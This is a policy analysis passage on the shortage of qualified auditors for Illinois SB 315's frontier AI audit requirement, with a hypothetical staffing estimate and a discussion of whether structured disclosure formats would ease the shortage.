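Technology trade groups argued that developers couldn't comply with the audit requirement in Illinois SB 315. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) calls it an "impossible compliance burden", arguing that there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits. CCIA's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) also objects that the requirement was impractical. In a letter opposing California's AB 1405, four business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

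These groups represent companies that would rather not pay for compulsory audits. But Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, agree with part of the objection. They write that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditors to use. This gap is probably real, since people on both sides of the policy describe it.

The standard reply to concerns about a shortage of qualified auditors is that the law gives the market time to fill it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* argues that the delay until 2028 lets developers, regulators and auditors prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the expertise. Legislators had postponed the deadline from 2027, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated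 that this left roughly a year and a half before the deadline.

It also helps that only the largest developers need an audit and that much of the work consists of checking documents and internal controls, which accountants and security assessors already do in other fields. The competence rule arose from a complaint by John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, who said he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor (WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). The amended text requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A general audit firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, though it would need to have worked with some already.

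New York City's hiring law led to the growth of specialist firms, which supports the claim that a legal duty creates a market. The quality of the audits is less encouraging, because many of the published ones contained impossible ratios. Illinois will probably find firms willing to sign a report, but it may not find enough that can recognize a badly designed safety test.

If legislators keep removing audit requirements because there are too few auditors, firms have little reason to train more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several California bills that lost their audit requirements before passing, including the state's 2025 frontier AI law. It interprets a letter from business groups as a sign that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and by what standard.

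### A rough staffing estimate

The first Illinois audits have not yet taken place, so this estimate uses invented figures. Suppose ten developers each need one audit a year, and each audit takes 2,000 hours. An auditor has about 1,200 hours a year for audits after training, administration and holidays. The ten audits would take 20,000 hours and require about 17 auditors.

Now suppose that half the work is finding and checking information in documents, and structured records cut the time this takes by a fifth. Each audit then takes 1,800 hours instead of 2,000, and 15 auditors are enough. The saving is modest because the auditors still have to judge what they find, as in the earlier 40-hour example.

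The result depends much more on the other assumptions than on the format:

| Assumption | Auditors needed with prose | Auditors needed with structured records |
|---|---|---|
| Ten audits of 2,000 hours | 17 | 15 |
| The same audits twice a year | 34 | 30 |
| Ten audits of 6,000 hours | 50 | 45 |
| Ten audits of 2,000 hours, all in the same three months | 67 | 60 |

The second row could happen. A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would make large developers retain a licensed auditor twice a year, according to the same committee. The last row shows why regulators should consider when audits are due. If every developer wants its report in the same quarter, peak demand for staff is four times as high, and spreading the audits over the year would help far more than a new form.

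Adding up hours also hides shortages of particular skills. Suppose each audit needs 200 hours from a biosecurity specialist, and the only one available has time for six audits a year. Structured records might save other people thousands of hours, but a seventh audit would be possible only if the records also shortened the specialist's work. A regulator that wants to relieve the shortage should ask which specialists are hardest to find and start with the record fields that would save them time.

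### Scarcity as a reason to adopt a format

Cutting the hours per audit by a tenth matters most when there are slightly too few auditors. Fifteen auditors with 18,000 hours between them can complete nine audits from prose or ten from structured records, so the format determines whether the tenth developer gets an audit. With 30 auditors, every developer gets one in either format, and structured records only make the audits cheaper.

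A lower audit bill alone is unlikely to persuade a large developer. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, cutting 200 hours from an audit would save $80,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Getting the audit done on time could be worth much more. A developer with orderly records might be able to hire a busy auditor who would turn down a developer with disorganized ones.

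An auditor who bills by the hour and has no other clients waiting loses income if structured records shorten her work. When auditors are scarce, she can sell the saved hours to another client, so she has more reason to ask for structured records and more power to insist on them. A small number of audit firms could also agree more quickly on a shared list of fields, since three could settle it in a few meetings, whereas 50 might take years.

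All of this is inference. It is consistent with Blankespoor's tentative finding that tagging increased disclosure most at companies followed by fewer analysts, since tags may matter more where fewer people have been reading closely. But those companies were required to tag.

### Scarcity as an obstacle

A shortage of reviewers may not be enough to make companies adopt structured disclosure when it is optional. FedRAMP started 2025 with a large backlog, yet none of that year's Rev5 submissions used its machine-readable format, partly because the format was complex.

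An AI developer might also see little point in converting its disclosures to a structured format. Building a structured record costs as much for 15 auditors as for thousands of investors. If its current auditor accepts PDF files, the developer may reasonably wait to see what other auditors want.

Auditors are scarce, but they probably still have time to help design the fields. If 15 auditors each spent 40 hours on a common format, they would use 600 hours, and the format would save 2,000 hours a year. The bigger difficulty is that every auditor benefits from the format whether or not she helped to write it, so each has a reason to leave the meetings to somebody else. Developers have more staff and could easily take the auditors' places. They might then choose fields that are convenient to report, such as the number of tests, and leave out awkward ones, such as how much time the outside evaluators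 had.

If there are very few auditors, one firm could dominate and turn its own checklist into the standard record. Every developer's disclosure would then omit whatever that firm overlooks. Brundage and colleagues want a large and diverse pool of auditors partly to avoid depending on a single method.

Checking the entries takes up some of the time the format saves. Suppose an auditor has to compare 100 entries in each record with the test logs, and each comparison takes an hour that she wouldn't have spent with a prose report. The saving falls from 200 hours per audit to 100, and the ten audits need 16 people instead of 15. If she skips these checks, she saves the time but may rely on false entries like those in Apple's app labels. Illinois gives developers some reason to be careful, because materially false statements about catastrophic risk can lead to penalties of up to $1 million for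 a first violation and $3 million for later ones, though somebody has to discover the falsehood first.

Other fields could provide a better test of which effect is stronger. American defence contractors and European makers of medical devices both depend on limited numbers of approved outside assessors. Researchers could check whether these assessors began to insist on standard forms when their queues were long, and whether applicants who used the forms got decisions sooner. The years before the SEC's mandate, when American companies could choose to file in XBRL, would be a weaker comparison because financial auditing was already an established profession. They could still show whether companies followed by many analysts volunteered more often than those followed by few.

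On present evidence, a shortage of auditors seems more likely to make a compulsory format useful than to lead to wide use of a voluntary one. Illinois already requires machine-readable summaries but has not set common fields for them. Its agency could ask the first auditors which facts took them longest to find, then use the answers to draft a short schema before the second round of audits. Illinois's first audits are due a year before California has to open its register, so those auditors' habits may be well established by the time California publishes a list of names.
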